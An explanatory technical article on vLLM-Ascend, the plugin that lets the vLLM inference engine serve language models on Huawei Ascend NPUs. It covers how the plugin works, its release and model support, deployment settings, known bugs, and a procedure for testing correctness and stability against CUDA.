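# vLLM-Ascend: running the vLLM inference engine on Huawei Ascend NPUs

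## How vLLM-Ascend connects vLLM to Huawei's chips

vLLM-Ascend is an open-source plugin that lets vLLM run on Huawei's Ascend chips. vLLM is an engine for serving large language models to many users at once. It grew up on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and on CUDA, the programming platform through which software uses those GPUs. Ascend chips are neural processing units (NPUs), which Huawei designs for the arithmetic of neural networks, and they come with a software stack of their own, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). The plugin fills the gap between vLLM and CANN. Whoever runs the server installs it next to vLLM, and the applications that send requests need no change.

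vLLM is a large project to attach a new chip to. Mo (2026), in *Building Open Source Inference Serving Systems*, counts more than 75,000 GitHub stars and 2,000 contributors. Mo, one of the project's leads, compares inference engines with operating systems: both hide complicated hardware behind an interface that programmers can use without studying the hardware.

### What an inference engine does

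A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that prefill is usually limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, while decode is limited by its memory bandwidth, because the chip has to load all the model's weights to compute one more token. Batching requests eases the memory limit because the chip can load the weights once and use them for many users.

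At every step the model's attention layers compare the newest token with all the earlier ones. They do this with two vectors per earlier token, a key and a value, which the engine keeps in a KV cache so that it need not recompute them. The cache grows quickly. vLLM divides it into blocks of 16 tokens by default, and in a standard transformer layer Gordic gives the size of a block as

2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number).

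With 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, the keys and values for 16 tokens take up 65,536 bytes in each layer. A model with 80 such layers needs about 5 megabytes for every 16 tokens, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 3.3 gigabytes.

vLLM is known for paged attention, a technique based on virtual memory in operating systems. Each request receives blocks of memory as it grows. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records where they are. This avoids reserving one continuous stretch for each request, long enough for the longest possible answer, which would leave most of the reserved memory unused. Mo puts the remaining waste below 4% and throughput at two to four times that of earlier systems.

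Continuous batching reduces the waste in fixed batches, where a finished request holds its place until the longest answer ends. After each step, vLLM removes finished requests from the batch and adds waiting ones. Its scheduler serves requests in decode first and uses the rest of the step's token budget for prefill. If it runs out of cache blocks, it can evict a low-priority request and recompute that request's cache later.

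### Why an engine for CUDA cannot simply run on an Ascend chip

Much of this is bookkeeping in Python, which runs on any host computer, but the code that controls the accelerator is written for Nvidia GPUs. In the August 2025 code that Gordic describes, a worker process claims a CUDA device, measures its free memory and selects an attention routine such as FlashAttention. It then records CUDA graphs, which are sequences of GPU work that the engine can replay without launching each operator separately. When a model spans several GPUs, they exchange data through Nvidia's communication library, NCCL. The operators, or kernels, are compiled for Nvidia's processors. An Ascend chip cannot run them, so it needs an equivalent for each one the model uses.

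Recompiling the source would not be enough either, because a fast kernel is written to fit a particular chip's layout, and Huawei's layout is different. Huawei bases these chips on its DaVinci architecture. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), which draws on two deployments of large models on Ascend, describes the architecture's core. A matrix unit, which Huawei calls the cube, multiplies dense matrices. A vector unit handles element-by-element work and sums, and a memory-transfer engine moves data through the levels of on-chip memory. The Ascend 910B2 has 24 cores, each with one cube and two vector units, and all of them share a second-level cache and high-bandwidth memory (*ENEC*, 2026). A vector unit works on data in a small local buffer, for example one of 192 kilobytes, so the programmer must split the data into pieces and plan how they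 move.

The newer Ascend 950 separates the units further. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that its cube and vector units are separate cores that can each run their own code. The chip also has small general-purpose processors for branching logic and an engine that handles communication between chips without taking time from the compute cores. A kernel that leaves any of these idle will be slow even if its results are correct.

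### One request on its way to the chip

When a prompt arrives at a server with Ascend chips, vLLM first handles it with code that doesn't depend on the make of the chip. vLLM's front end converts the prompt into token IDs and queues the request. Its scheduler then selects the requests for the next step and assigns their cache blocks.

The Ascend-specific code begins with the worker, the process that drives a chip. The worker passes the step to a model runner, which prepares the arrays that the model needs. vLLM's *Prepare inputs for model forwarding* contains an example small enough to follow by hand. Blocks hold two tokens, a step may process ten tokens at most, and three requests, here A, B and C, arrive with prompts of 3, 2 and 8 tokens. The first step takes all of A and B and five tokens of C. The block table gives A blocks 1 and 2, B block 3, and C blocks 4, 5 and 6. To find where the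 cache entry for a token belongs, the runner takes the token's position in its request, counting from zero, and computes

slot = (block number from the table) × 2 + (position mod 2).

A's third token has position 2, which falls in A's second block. That is block 2 in the device's memory, so the entry goes to slot 4. In the next step, A and B each decode one token while C finishes its prompt, all in the same batch. B's cache no longer fits in block 3, so B also gets block 7. The two blocks are not adjacent in memory, so the attention code uses the table to find them.

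The runner then passes the tokens, their positions and this attention data to the model, which is written in PyTorch, the standard framework for neural networks. On an Ascend chip, an adapter called torch_npu replaces the CUDA backend that PyTorch uses on GPUs, and maps each PyTorch operation onto a CANN kernel. Attention must read the paged cache, so vLLM-Ascend supplies its own attention code. The plugin also has its own versions of some models and its own code for quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits.

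CANN is the layer below torch_npu. Huawei's *Open Architecture* lists its components, which include an operator library with fused operators for language models, a graph engine, a communication library, a runtime and the drivers. Programmers write new operators in Ascend C, a C++ programming model that comes with CANN. The runtime interface is ACL, also known as AscendCL, and its functions include runtime management and calls to single operators, according to Huawei's *Introduction* to CANN. Because everything passes through this interface, *FlexNPU* (2026) can share chips between applications by intercepting AscendCL calls, without changes to the model code, the serving framework or the driver.

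If the model spans several chips, the chips combine their partial results through HCCL, Huawei's counterpart to NCCL. Some CANN operators merge this communication with computation in a single kernel. Shan and colleagues found two of these operators in the decode steps of DeepSeek V4, a mixture-of-experts model. The two operators send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and gather the results. At the end of the step, the runner samples a token for each request, and vLLM's core code turns it into text.

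| Job | On Ascend | On Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and cache bookkeeping | vLLM core | vLLM core |
| Driving the chip and preparing inputs | vLLM-Ascend worker and model runner | vLLM's GPU worker and model runner |
| Attention over the paged cache | vLLM-Ascend attention backends | FlashAttention and similar kernels |
| Carrying out PyTorch operations | torch_npu | PyTorch's CUDA backend |
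| Ready-made operators | CANN operator library | cuBLAS, cuDNN and other CUDA libraries |
| Writing new operators | Ascend C | CUDA C++ |
| Recording and replaying a step | ACL Graph | CUDA Graphs |
| Communication between chips | HCCL | NCCL |
| Memory and job control | ACL runtime | CUDA runtime |
| Matrix arithmetic | Cube unit | Tensor Cores |

The pairs in the table do similar jobs but are not interchangeable. Yu notes that the Ascend inference path lacks a just-in-time kernel compiler like TorchInductor, which on the CUDA side generates kernels for operations that no library covers. On Ascend, kernels must come from the operator library or be compiled in advance. Where these kernels do not cover an operation or a tensor shape, the engine falls back to eager mode and launches operators separately.

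For graph replay, vLLM decides when to record a graph and which batch sizes to record, and the plugin supplies the wrapper that does the recording on Ascend. Some Ascend attention operators need fresh data, such as current sequence lengths, even when the rest of the graph stays fixed, so the plugin must update that data before each replay and in the right order. According to vLLM-Ascend's *ACL Graph*, a replay that starts before its update has finished may produce wrong results or hang.

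### How vLLM finds and loads the plugin

vLLM reaches all this code through a class named Platform, which collects whatever depends on the hardware. By the count in *vLLM Platform System* (2026), about 300 files of the core engine consult the current platform object. A new chip needs its own subclass of Platform, and vLLM then calls the subclass's methods wherever it would otherwise have needed a special case for the chip.

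Backend developers start with that subclass, which in vLLM-Ascend is NPUPlatform. vLLM's *Plugin System*, the current guide for plugin writers, requires the subclass to specify, at minimum, the device type for PyTorch and the classes for attention and for communication between devices. Another method, `check_and_update_config`, runs very early in startup. The plugin must use it to set the worker class and can also use it to adjust settings such as the cache block size.

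Next come the classes that do the work:

- The Worker sets up the device, loads the weights, measures how much memory remains for the KV cache and allocates it. vLLM calls its `execute_model` function at every step.
- The ModelRunner, which the worker creates, prepares the inputs and runs the model.
- The AttentionBackend computes attention on the chip.
- The Communicator carries out collective operations, such as adding up partial results from several chips.

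Developers can use PyTorch's native versions of ordinary operations, though these may be slow, and replace the important ones with custom operators. Optional features need additional functions. Speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens and then checks them, needs a function that returns the draft tokens. Graph mode needs one that warms up and records the model.

Registration uses entry points, a standard Python packaging feature that lets one package expose a function to another. vLLM-Ascend's package metadata defines an entry point named `ascend` in the group `vllm.platform_plugins`, with the value `vllm_ascend:register`. When vLLM starts, it searches the installed packages for that group and calls the function. A register function returns the full name of the Platform class, or nothing if the hardware is absent. vLLM repeats the search in every process it creates, because a server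 with several chips runs several workers and each needs the plugin.

For the user, this comes down to one command, assuming that the Ascend driver and CANN are already on the machine:

`pip install vllm vllm-ascend`

The startup log then lists the plugins in the platform group, including the `ascend` entry, and reports that it has loaded. The line "Platform plugin ascend is activated" confirms that vLLM has chosen the Ascend platform, but not that a particular model will work there. Each release of the plugin also requires specific versions of CANN, PyTorch and torch_npu, along with the matching version of vLLM, which the command does not show.

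### Where the plugin came from and who maintains it

Before the plugin, Huawei adapted vLLM more crudely, by replacing some of its files and adding new ones for the NPU. The directory tree in Huawei's *参考代码* ("Reference code") for vLLM 0.6.2 shows both kinds of file in a folder named `cover`, including replacements for vLLM's configuration and engine code. Huawei would have had to redo these changes for every new vLLM release.

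vLLM's maintainers had the opposite problem, too much hardware code inside the engine. The hardware-plugin proposal of December 2024, on vLLM's issue tracker, lists eight backends already in the core, from Nvidia and AMD GPUs to Google's TPUs, and two more waiting to join, Ascend and IBM's Spyre. Each had its own executor, worker, model runner and attention code, with special cases scattered through the project. Each also needed test machines and people to keep it working. When a backend's maintainers were absent, new features for everyone else became harder to add. Moving backends into separate packages would let the core developers work on general features. It fits a wider policy, too: the maintainers write in vLLM's *Governance Process* that the codebase cannot cover every use case.

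The proposal allowed a plugin to live anywhere, but a backend inside the vLLM project needed automated tests on real hardware, developers who would keep contributing, and releases in step with vLLM's. vLLM-Ascend was developed inside the project. According to the developers' timeline on its package page, the vLLM community created the repository in February 2025, and the first official release, v0.7.3, followed in May. vLLM (2025) announced the plugin mechanism on 12 May, with Ascend as the worked example.

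The acknowledgements in that announcement credit Xiyuan Wang, Shanshan Shen, Chenguang Li and Mengqing Cao, of the "Ascend team on vLLM", with designing and building the mechanism. They also credit engineers on the IBM Spyre team with the design for replaceable schedulers, and vLLM maintainers, including Kaichao You and Simon Mo, with related restructuring and review.

The home page of vLLM-Ascend's documentation calls the plugin "community-maintained", while Yu calls it a vendor plugin. The formal rules favour the project's description. Under vLLM-Ascend's *Governance*, the vLLM community has the final decision on maintainers, and membership belongs to individuals, not companies. Yu's term fits the plugin's dependence on Huawei, which makes the chip and CANN, because volunteers cannot add a missing driver feature from the plugin's repository. vLLM-Ascend's *Maintainers and contributors*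 (2025) names Xiyuan Wang and Yikun Jiang among the first four maintainers. According to vLLM's *Committers*, both now share responsibility with Kaichao You for vLLM's plugin interface, so they also have a say in the interface that vLLM-Ascend relies on.

Other chipmakers have since adopted the plugin mechanism. In vLLM's *Serving LLMs on Tenstorrent Hardware* (2026), engineers at the chip company Tenstorrent credit the Ascend team for it. They chose a plugin over a fork, a separate copy of the whole engine, because users of a fork can end up months behind the original. Tenstorrent's chips differ from GPUs more than Huawei's do, but the engineers still kept all their code outside vLLM's core. They gave up one early design because it would have required changes well beyond what the plugin interface allows.

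### The cost of staying outside the core

vLLM-Ascend has not managed with the official interface alone. Where the interface offers no hook, the plugin replaces pieces of vLLM in memory as the program starts, a technique known as patching. One group of patches changes vLLM's main process and another changes the workers. The developer guide for vLLM-Ascend calls patching "just a temporary solution" and asks contributors to avoid it unless there is no other way. Anyone who adds a patch must explain why it is necessary and how the project will eventually remove it. The better remedy is to change vLLM itself, but the two projects release on different schedules and the plugin cannot always wait.

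A patch relies on the internal details of a particular vLLM version, and those details change between versions. The official interface changes too. In v0.13.0, vLLM dropped an argument from the method that selects the attention backend. It dropped the platform function for setting random seeds in v0.16.0 and an argument for validating requests in v0.18.0. The maintainers promise to preserve documented functions such as model registration, but plugin developers must keep the rest compatible with the vLLM version they target. Yu judges that vLLM-Ascend reimplements or overrides substantial portions of vLLM, and that it only partly matches the features of the CUDA path, to a degree that varies by version.

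By default, the plugin cannot patch code in the separate process where vLLM's current engine runs the scheduler. A developer who needs to change that code must override the core process classes entirely. Editing vLLM's source can also change its version string to one the plugin doesn't recognise. The patches for that version then do not work as expected until the operator sets the environment variable `VLLM_VERSION`.

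## Choosing the chip, the release and the settings for a model

Installing vLLM-Ascend takes one command, but deploying a model also requires choosing a chip, a release and settings. The chip limits which number formats and models can be used, the release limits them further, and the model's size determines how many chips it needs.

### The chip

The documentation groups Ascend hardware into families whose names differ from the chip names. A2 covers the Ascend 910B series. In *Question about vLLM and vLLM Ascend verisoning policy* (2025), a vLLM forum thread, a user with an Ascend 910B3 had concluded that the plugin did not support the chip, then learned that it belonged to A2. A3 is the next generation. The Ascend 950, called "A5" in earlier wording of vLLM-Ascend's *Release Notes*, comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT. The 310P is a smaller inference chip, found on the Atlas 300I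 Duo card.

The families differ in the number formats they can use. Developers often publish a model's weights in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Quantized formats take less space. W8A8 uses 8 bits for each weight and each activation (a value passed between layers), and W4A8 cuts the weights to 4 bits. The Ascend 950 adds support for MXFP8 and MXFP4, 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats in which each small block of numbers shares a scale factor.

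| Family | Number formats | Generative models with full support |
|---|---|---|
| A2 and A3 | BF16, W8A8, W4A8 | The longest list |
| Ascend 950 | MXFP8, MXFP4, W8A8, W4A8, and BF16 for some models | Eleven, all on the 950DT |
| 310P | FP16 and W8A8, but not BF16 | Nine, all from the Qwen family |

A2 and A3 are the most mature choice. vLLM-Ascend's *Supported Models* usually treats them together, but A3 has an advantage with the largest models. Kimi-K3 runs on A3 but not on A2. GLM-5.3 can handle a context of a million tokens on A3, compared with 135,000 on A2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs two A3 servers or four A2 servers.

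Model support for the Ascend 950 is catching up quickly. vLLM-Ascend's list for v0.23.0, the stable release of August 2026, has six fully supported generative models for the chip, and the newest list has eleven. A buyer should still check the exact version of the chip, because the newest list names the 950PR only for Gemma 4, which is experimental, and for four embedding and ranking models that the maintainers have dropped. Customers can also rent the chip through Huawei Cloud, which scheduled its Ascend 950 cluster service to start on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

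The 310P suits smaller jobs. vLLM-Ascend has officially supported it since v0.18.0 in April 2026, and the chip needs its own CANN package. It cannot separate prefill from decode or use LoRA, a method of adding small fine-tuned weights to a model. It supports contexts of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens for the older Qwen3 models and up to 256,000 for Qwen3.5 and later.

Memory varies from card to card, so anyone planning a deployment needs the figure for the exact product. The Ascend 910 cards in the worked example below have 64 GB each.

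### The release

A plugin release has the same version number as the vLLM release it matches, so vLLM-Ascend v0.23.0 goes with vLLM v0.23.0. An ending such as `rc1` marks a release candidate for early testing, and `post1` marks a later fix to a final release. Under vLLM-Ascend's *Versioning Policy*, final releases usually come every three months and candidates come as needed.

The version number also determines which versions of most of the underlying software are needed. According to vLLM-Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026), v0.23.0rc1, released on 20 July 2026, requires vLLM v0.23.0, Python 3.10 to 3.12, CANN 9.0.1, PyTorch 2.10.0, torch_npu 2.10.0.post2 and version 3.2.1 of Triton Ascend, a compiler for custom kernels. The final v0.23.0 followed less than four weeks later and needed a newer CANN and a newer torch_npu, so even moving from a release candidate to its final release can mean replacing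 both.

| Plugin release | Date in 2026 | CANN | PyTorch | torch_npu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.18.0 | 30 April | 8.5.1 | 2.9.0 | 2.9.0.post1 |
| v0.23.0rc1 | 20 July | 9.0.1 | 2.10.0 | 2.10.0.post2 |
| v0.23.0 | 16 August | 9.1.0 | 2.10.0 | 2.10.0.post4 |
| v0.30.0rc2 | 13 October | 9.2.0 | 2.10.0 | 2.10.0.post7 |
| v0.30.0 | 29 October | 9.2.1 | 2.10.0 | 2.10.0.post7 |

As of early December 2026, the newest stable release is v0.30.0 and the newest release candidate is v0.32.0rc1, from 10 November. The plugin's main branch tracks vLLM v0.34.0, so the stable release is four minor versions behind vLLM and the candidate is two behind.

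The gap was wider in the summer. When vLLM published *Release v0.28.0* in late August, the newest plugin release of any kind was v0.23.0, five versions behind. That is a lot of missing code, since v0.28.0 alone contained 584 commits from 270 contributors.

Version numbers are only a rough measure of the lag, though, because vLLM releases new versions quickly. In time, the lag is about one to two months. Users on vLLM's forum were discussing vLLM 0.23.0 by 23 June, at least 27 days before the plugin's release candidate for that version and 54 days before its final release. The plugin skipped v0.28.0, so Ascend users who wanted that version's new features had to wait for v0.30.0rc1 on 11 October or the stable v0.30.0 at the end of the month.

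For production, v0.30.0 is the sensible default. Candidates may rely on monthly development builds of torch_npu, which the policy bars from final releases, and the compatibility table has no row for v0.32.0rc1. The installer should pin both packages to the same version:

`pip install vllm==0.30.0 vllm-ascend==0.30.0`

An operator who must use an older version of CANN can stay on an older branch, since the maintainers still promise automated tests for v0.23.0, v0.18.0 and v0.13.0. An old launch script may need editing to work after an upgrade, because the developers change settings between releases. In v0.20.2rc1 they moved several options from environment variables into the plugin's configuration, and in v0.23.0rc1 they split one option for 8-bit caches into two.

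### The model

The maintainers give each model a status. "Supported" models have met their standards for function and performance and are fit for production. "Experimental" models basically work but may be unstable. "Unmaintained" models were once supported, but the maintainers will not fix them and advise against using them in new projects.

The table below shows the newest status of the main model families on A2, A3 and Ascend 950 chips. In a name such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 397B means the model has 397 billion parameters in total, and A17B means it uses 17 billion of them for each token.

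| Family | Supported | Experimental | Unmaintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash | | V3, V3.1, V3.2, R1, OCR2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba), text | Qwen3 dense models, Qwen3-30B-A3B | | Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Qwen3-Next |
| Qwen, multimodal | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Omni |
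| GLM (Z.ai) | 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.3-Flash | | 4.x, 5 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K2.6, K3 | | K2-Thinking, K2.5 |
| MiniMax | M3 | M3.1-Flash | M2.5, M2.7 |

vLLM-Ascend adds support for new models early and also ends it early. DeepSeek V4 first appeared in the release notes for v0.20.2rc1 on 3 June 2026, and Ascend 950 support for it followed on 16 June. GLM-4.x was listed as experimental for v0.13.0, the stable release of February. It had full support by v0.23.0 and is now unmaintained. DeepSeek R1 and V3.2 also had full support in v0.23.0. A company whose service uses one of these models can stay on the v0.23.0 branch, but should plan to move to a newer model.

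American and European models are less well supported. In the list for v0.23.0, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Phi and the older Gemma models are experimental, and Llama 4 is unsupported. Gemma 4 is experimental in the newest list.

A model with full support may still not work with every feature. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has full support on A2 and A3 in v0.23.0, but speculative decoding is experimental and separating prefill from decode does not work. The documentation labelled "latest" follows the newest release candidate, so someone who installs v0.30.0 should check the list for that version.

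### Number format and parallel layout

Weights usually take up most of a chip's memory, so the number format largely determines how many chips a model needs. A parameter takes two bytes in BF16, one byte in an 8-bit format and half a byte in a 4-bit one, plus a little for scale factors. Some formats also compress the KV cache, which leaves room for more or longer conversations. The C8 in W8A8C8, for example, stands for an 8-bit cache.

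The safest format is the one the maintainers list for that combination of model and chip. For GLM-5.3, that is W8A8C8 on A2 and A3, while the Ascend 950 can use MXFP8 or MXFP4 versions. Smaller formats carry more risk. For example, in v0.21.0rc1, GLM-5 in W4A8 could return inaccurate output on CANN 9.0 with MC2, which merges the communication between experts with their computation.

When a model is too big for one chip, vLLM can divide the work in several ways and combine them:

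- Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the chips, which then have to exchange results within each layer.
- Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers into stages, so the chips exchange data only where one stage ends and the next begins.
- Data parallelism runs copies of the model side by side, which serves more users but doesn't make a large model fit.
- Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over the chips.

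Yu had to combine tensor and pipeline parallelism to serve a multimodal version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with about 540 GB of BF16 weights, on a server with 16 cards. Eight-way tensor parallelism would need

540 GB ÷ 8 = 67.5 GB per card,

which is more than the card's 64 GB even before the KV cache. Splitting each layer 16 ways would solve this, but the way the model groups its attention heads limits tensor parallelism to eight. Yu therefore added a second pipeline stage, so that eight cards hold one part of the layers and eight hold the rest. That brings the weights down to

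540 GB ÷ 16 ≈ 34 GB per card.

Each card also holds a copy of the vision tower, the part of the model that processes images, which takes up about 2 GB. Yu let vLLM use 92% of the card's memory, or about 59 GB. This leaves

59 − 34 − 2 = 23 GB

for the KV cache and activations.

Quantization would have allowed a simpler layout. Yu's other model, a text-only DeepSeek-V4-Flash in W8A8, takes up about 300 GB, or 37.5 GB per card on eight cards. It fits without a second pipeline stage, so Yu could use the other eight cards for data parallelism.

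The simpler layout is also closer to what the maintainers support. Their v0.23.0 list includes tensor, expert and data parallelism for DeepSeek V4-Flash on A2 and A3, but the entry for pipeline parallelism is blank. On the Ascend 950, the pipeline entry has a tick and the tensor entry is blank, so a layout that works on one chip family may not work on another.

### Eager mode and graph mode

Eager mode launches every operator separately. It is the most robust option, but it can be slow in decode, where many operators finish so quickly that the chip waits for the host. Graph replay avoids most of that waiting. Each recorded graph has a fixed shape, so vLLM records graphs for several batch sizes and pads smaller batches to fit.

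Piecewise capture divides the model at its attention operators. The pieces in between run as graphs while attention runs eagerly. This suits steps that mix prefill and decode, because their attention varies most. Full capture puts the whole step, including attention, into one graph. It saves the most launches and works best in decode, where every request adds the same small number of tokens. `FULL_DECODE_ONLY` uses full graphs for decode and no graphs for other steps. `FULL_AND_PIECEWISE` also uses full graphs for decode, but uses piecewise graphs for the rest.

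Piecewise capture produces many graphs. A model with 60 layers has about 61 pieces, so recording it at 30 batch sizes takes about 1,830 graphs. Older Ascend software could not hold many because graphs use a limited supply of streams, the queues that feed work to the chip, so the plugin had to drop some batch sizes. In v0.21.0rc1 the developers removed that workaround and added `FULL_AND_PIECEWISE`. With HDK 25.5.1 (Huawei's driver and firmware package) and CANN 8.5.0 or later, an A3 can hold about 32,000 graphs and an Ascend 950 about 64,000. On older versions, capture may fail or fall back to piecewise mode.

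Graphs also use memory. With a plugin from the 0.13 series, Yu saw a warning that capturing too many batch sizes in full mode could exhaust memory or hang the server. Since v0.21.0rc1, the plugin has estimated the memory for graphs before allocating the KV cache, which should make running out of memory less likely. Capturing fewer batch sizes is still a simple remedy.

### Multi-token prediction and separate prefill

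Multi-token prediction (MTP) is a form of speculative decoding in which a small extra part of the model produces the drafts. If the main model accepts each draft with probability p, provided it has accepted the ones before, then a step with k drafts yields on average

1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ tokens.

At p = 0.8, one draft gives 1.8 tokens per step and three drafts give about 2.95. At p = 0.4, three drafts give only 1.62, and drafting and checking may take more time than they save. Whether MTP is worth using therefore depends on the acceptance rate, which an operator should measure on real requests. Before v0.23.0rc1, MTP could also silently corrupt the output of Qwen3.5 and similar models when they reused cached prompts.

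Prefill and decode can run on separate groups of chips, so that a long prompt doesn't delay users who are already receiving an answer and each group can use the layout that suits its phase. The servers must then move the KV cache from the prefill group to the decode group, usually through a transfer library such as Mooncake. This transfer can introduce errors. In v0.23.0rc1, for example, numerical errors could appear if the receiving side began rearranging the cache before all of it had arrived.

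Many of the problems in the release notes affect combinations of features.

| Release | Combination | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| v0.18.0 | Automatic balancing of experts with W4A8 | Unsupported |
| v0.21.0rc1 | Expert parallelism with full graphs, on GLM-5.1 | Graph failures; turning off expert parallelism or using piecewise or eager mode avoids them |
| v0.21.0rc1 | MTP with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The server may shut down |
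| v0.21.0rc1 | MTP with three drafts and FlashComm (a communication optimization), on GLM-5 in W4A8 | Much lower acceptance rate |
| v0.22.1rc1 | MTP with separate prefill, on Qwen3.x | Leftover cache data can make output inaccurate |
| v0.23.0rc1 | Pipeline parallelism with prefill context parallelism, which splits a long prompt across chips | Unsupported |
| v0.23.0rc1 | Separate prefill without MTP, on Qwen3.5-397B in MXFP8 on the Ascend 950 | Output alternates between correct and incorrect |

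Later releases may have fixed some of these, so an operator should check the installed version's release notes for each one. Yu recommends starting with the fragile features off and turning each one on only after testing it with the real workload. For a first run, that means eager mode, no MTP, prefill and decode on the same chips, and no more kinds of parallelism than the model needs to fit.

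## Testing correctness, stability and speed against CUDA

Even with a cautious configuration, a server can start normally and then return wrong answers or fail under load. Yu encountered both problems while deploying two large models on one server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. The resulting field study, from July 2026, illustrates what a test has to catch.

### Two deployments on one server

Yu used the text-only DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an automatic judge. It used a rubric to score twenty other language models' answers to questions about values and safety. With tens of thousands of prompts per model, throughput and reliability mattered more than quick replies. Yu ran the multimodal model from the memory example above in eager mode. That model joins DeepSeek's decoder to the vision tower of a Qwen3.5 model.

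To get both working, Yu wrote twelve patches to the plugin's source code and applied them at every startup. Some fixed immediate crashes, and others fixed faults that appeared only with real prompts. For example, the plugin set up part of the attention cache only for models labelled as text-only, so the multimodal model started normally but crashed on its first real prefill. The plugin also sized one buffer from a trial run of decode, so the buffer was too small for a later prompt.

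The most dangerous bug damaged the model's internal data without crashing the server, which kept answering. DeepSeek V4 carries several parallel versions of each token's internal state from layer to layer. In the multimodal model, the plugin merged these versions into one at the end of the first pipeline stage, and the second stage copied that one to rebuild the full set. The copies were identical, so the rest of the model lost the differences between the original versions. Yu's fix sends the full set to the next stage and merges it only after the last one. The plugin's text-only reference deployment has a single stage, so it had never run the faulty code.

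Yu checked the repaired model on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, two sets of exam-style questions about images. It scored 57.8% on 900 MMMU questions and 48.0% on 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, which matched or exceeded its scores in its native framework. This rules out gross corruption, but a subtle error could go undetected because a score from 900 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Yu reports no such score for the judge.

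Under sustained load, the chips' compute cores also failed intermittently (error codes 507015 and 507035), with a message that the memory-transfer engine had used an out-of-range address. Each failure killed the worker process. The faults arose inside compiled operators, so Yu could not debug them from the serving software. Instead, Yu used a watchdog program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Each restart was a cold start that interrupted service for several minutes.

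The judge's total throughput peaked at about four concurrent request streams, when almost no requests were waiting. At six streams, dozens of requests were waiting, more requests timed out or came back unreadable, and total throughput fell. Throughput per stream had dropped roughly five-fold. Each stream must have carried several requests at once for dozens to be waiting, so four streams does not necessarily mean four users. Yu attributes the low peak to the operator library and the scheduler, but gives no GPU throughput for the same workload.

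The study has limits, most of which Yu points out. It covers one server and two demanding models, and its speed measurements are coarse. Simpler dense models would probably cause less trouble. Yu also used a plugin from the 0.13 series, whose final version came out on 6 February 2026, four months before DeepSeek V4 first appeared in vLLM-Ascend's release notes. Yu's container did include a DeepSeek V4 model file, so it may have been an early or special build, and some of the twelve patches may have repaired unfinished support.

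### What later releases fixed

The maintainers have since worked on several of the same areas. In v0.21.0rc1 they fixed "multiple DeepSeek V4 PP issues" (PP is pipeline parallelism), but the release notes do not identify the bugs, so operators cannot assume that the silent corruption was one of them. In v0.20.2rc1 they fixed problems with DeepSeek V4 and FlashComm, which Yu had to turn off for the multimodal model, and added an end-to-end test of DeepSeek V4 on four cards.

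Other models and setups had problems of their own:

| Release | Model or component | Known issue |
|---|---|---|
| v0.21.0rc1 | GLM-5.1 with separate prefill and 200,000-token inputs | The prefill server can hang after long service, with a compute-core timeout |
| v0.22.1rc1 | MiniMax 2.7 on two servers with 16 cards | The service may hang or crash after 10 to 20 minutes under load |
| v0.23.0rc1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on A3 and Ascend 950 | Memory use can keep growing until the service becomes unstable or runs out |
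| v0.23.0rc1 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with separate prefill | Output throughput can be about 15% lower than in v0.18.0 |
| v0.23.0rc1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B at batch size 1 | Each token can take 1 to 2 ms longer |
| v0.23.0rc1 | Load-balancing proxy | A decode error can reach the client as an empty reply with a success code |

The memory growth occurs in deployments with and without separate prefill, so switching between the two doesn't avoid it. The 15% regression may never be fixed, because the maintainers have since dropped DeepSeek V3.1. A simple watchdog could receive a success code despite the proxy fault and leave the broken server running.

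These issues date from June and July 2026, and two stable releases have followed. Testing is the only safe way to find out whether a current installation still has them.

### A test procedure

Yu's advice and the known issues suggest five steps.

1. Compare the output with a trusted implementation, such as vLLM on an Nvidia GPU or the model's native framework. Use the same weights and precision if possible, because quantization changes the output too.
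2. Send real requests. Include the longest prompts the service will accept, images if it takes them, and repeated prompts that reuse the cache. Mix long and short requests in the same batch.
3. Raise concurrency step by step, for example from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 requests. At each level, record total throughput, the number of requests waiting, the time to the first token, the time per later token and the failures. Set the limit at the highest level that meets the latency target without a growing queue.
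4. Hold that load for several hours and watch the memory. A five-minute benchmark would have missed the MiniMax crash. Then kill a worker on purpose, to check that the watchdog notices and to time the restart.
5. Repeat all of this after every upgrade of the plugin, CANN or the driver. Yu also recommends sending a copy of live traffic to one upgraded server before upgrading the rest.

The first step needs care because two correct servers can give different answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the answers diverge from there. A more reliable test is to give both servers the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each token in it, which vLLM returns through its `prompt_logprobs` option. Small differences are normal, but large ones are a reason to compare the servers layer by layer. In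 Yu's case, that comparison would have traced the corruption to the boundary between the two pipeline stages.

That comparison tests only prefill, because the servers process the text instead of generating it. Decode uses different operators and often a recorded graph, so it needs its own test with questions that have known answers. The test should run at the planned concurrency, since some faults appear only in large or mixed batches.

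### How to compare speed fairly

A fair speed comparison uses the same model, precision, prompt and output lengths, and latency target. Its results are also labeled as per chip, per watt or per unit of cost.

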